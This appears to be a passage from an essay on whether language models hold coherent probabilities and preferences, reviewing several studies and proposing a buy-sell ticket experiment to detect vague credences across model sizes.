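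When the records stated every probability, all seven models were almost perfectly consistent on the simpler problems. The largest gaps came when the records used words like "usually" and the claim depended on several linked facts. More reasoning didn't explain the differences, since the two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. Larger gaps went with larger errors, so a user could spot some unreliable answers without knowing the truth.

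The evidence about preferences is more mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that larger models were more decisive and that a utility function described their choices better, with circular preferences falling below 1 per cent in the largest. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) had models compare statements that varied in graded steps and found less coherence than earlier work had claimed. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6. With reasoning off, they scored 54.1 and 41.3, both below the 58.2 that the even smaller Nano scored with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore mattered more than size, at least in that family.

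*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) partly reconciles the conflicting findings. It found that models were coherent about the economic content of a choice but could still be swayed by economically irrelevant features. A study that holds those features fixed will therefore find more coherence than one that varies them.

Neither result about model size shows whether larger models lose the gaps in their preferences. Forcing a model to choose between two options can hide these gaps, but Thornley's test, which slightly improves one option, could reveal them.

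Developers could also train systems directly to be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the best available Dutch book as a penalty, which is zero only when the stated probabilities fit a single probability function. A system trained this way would become consistent whether or not its evidence supported its numbers, so we could learn very little about Knightian uncertainty from its coherence.

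### From these systems to a superintelligence

The infra-Bayesian agent was cautious because its programmers gave it a cautious rule, and a far more capable agent with a different rule would behave differently. Language models' attitudes toward unknown odds may come from human writing, and prompts and pictures can change them. Neither case shows a stable trend that could be extended to a superintelligence. The coherence results carry over a little better, since a system with more computing power could check its answers against one another. But coherence only means that a reasoner's probabilities are consistent with one another, and two coherent reasoners can still disagree about the price of copper.

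A more useful experiment would ask systems to act as both buyers and sellers. A developer could train several sizes of one model on the same data, then give each the same file of evidence about whether an event will happen. Each system would name the most it would pay for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens, and the least it would accept to sell one. Drawing the price at random would remove any reason to haggle. The experimenters would ask in separate sessions and in many wordings, so that they didn't mistake noise for a gap between the two prices. Rewards would be something that affected the system's later tasks, such as computing time. The experimenters would also vary the amount of evidence in the file and repeat everything with models from other developers.

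As with the rain tickets, a gap between the two prices would point to a set of probabilities. If the gap closed as models grew, and models from different developers gave nearly the same price, vague odds would look like a limitation of weaker reasoners. If each model's gap closed but one gave 35 dollars and another 55, greater ability would have made the credences sharp but not well grounded. If the gap stayed wide in the largest models and narrowed only when the file contained more evidence, the models would be behaving as Joyce and Walley think a reasoner should.
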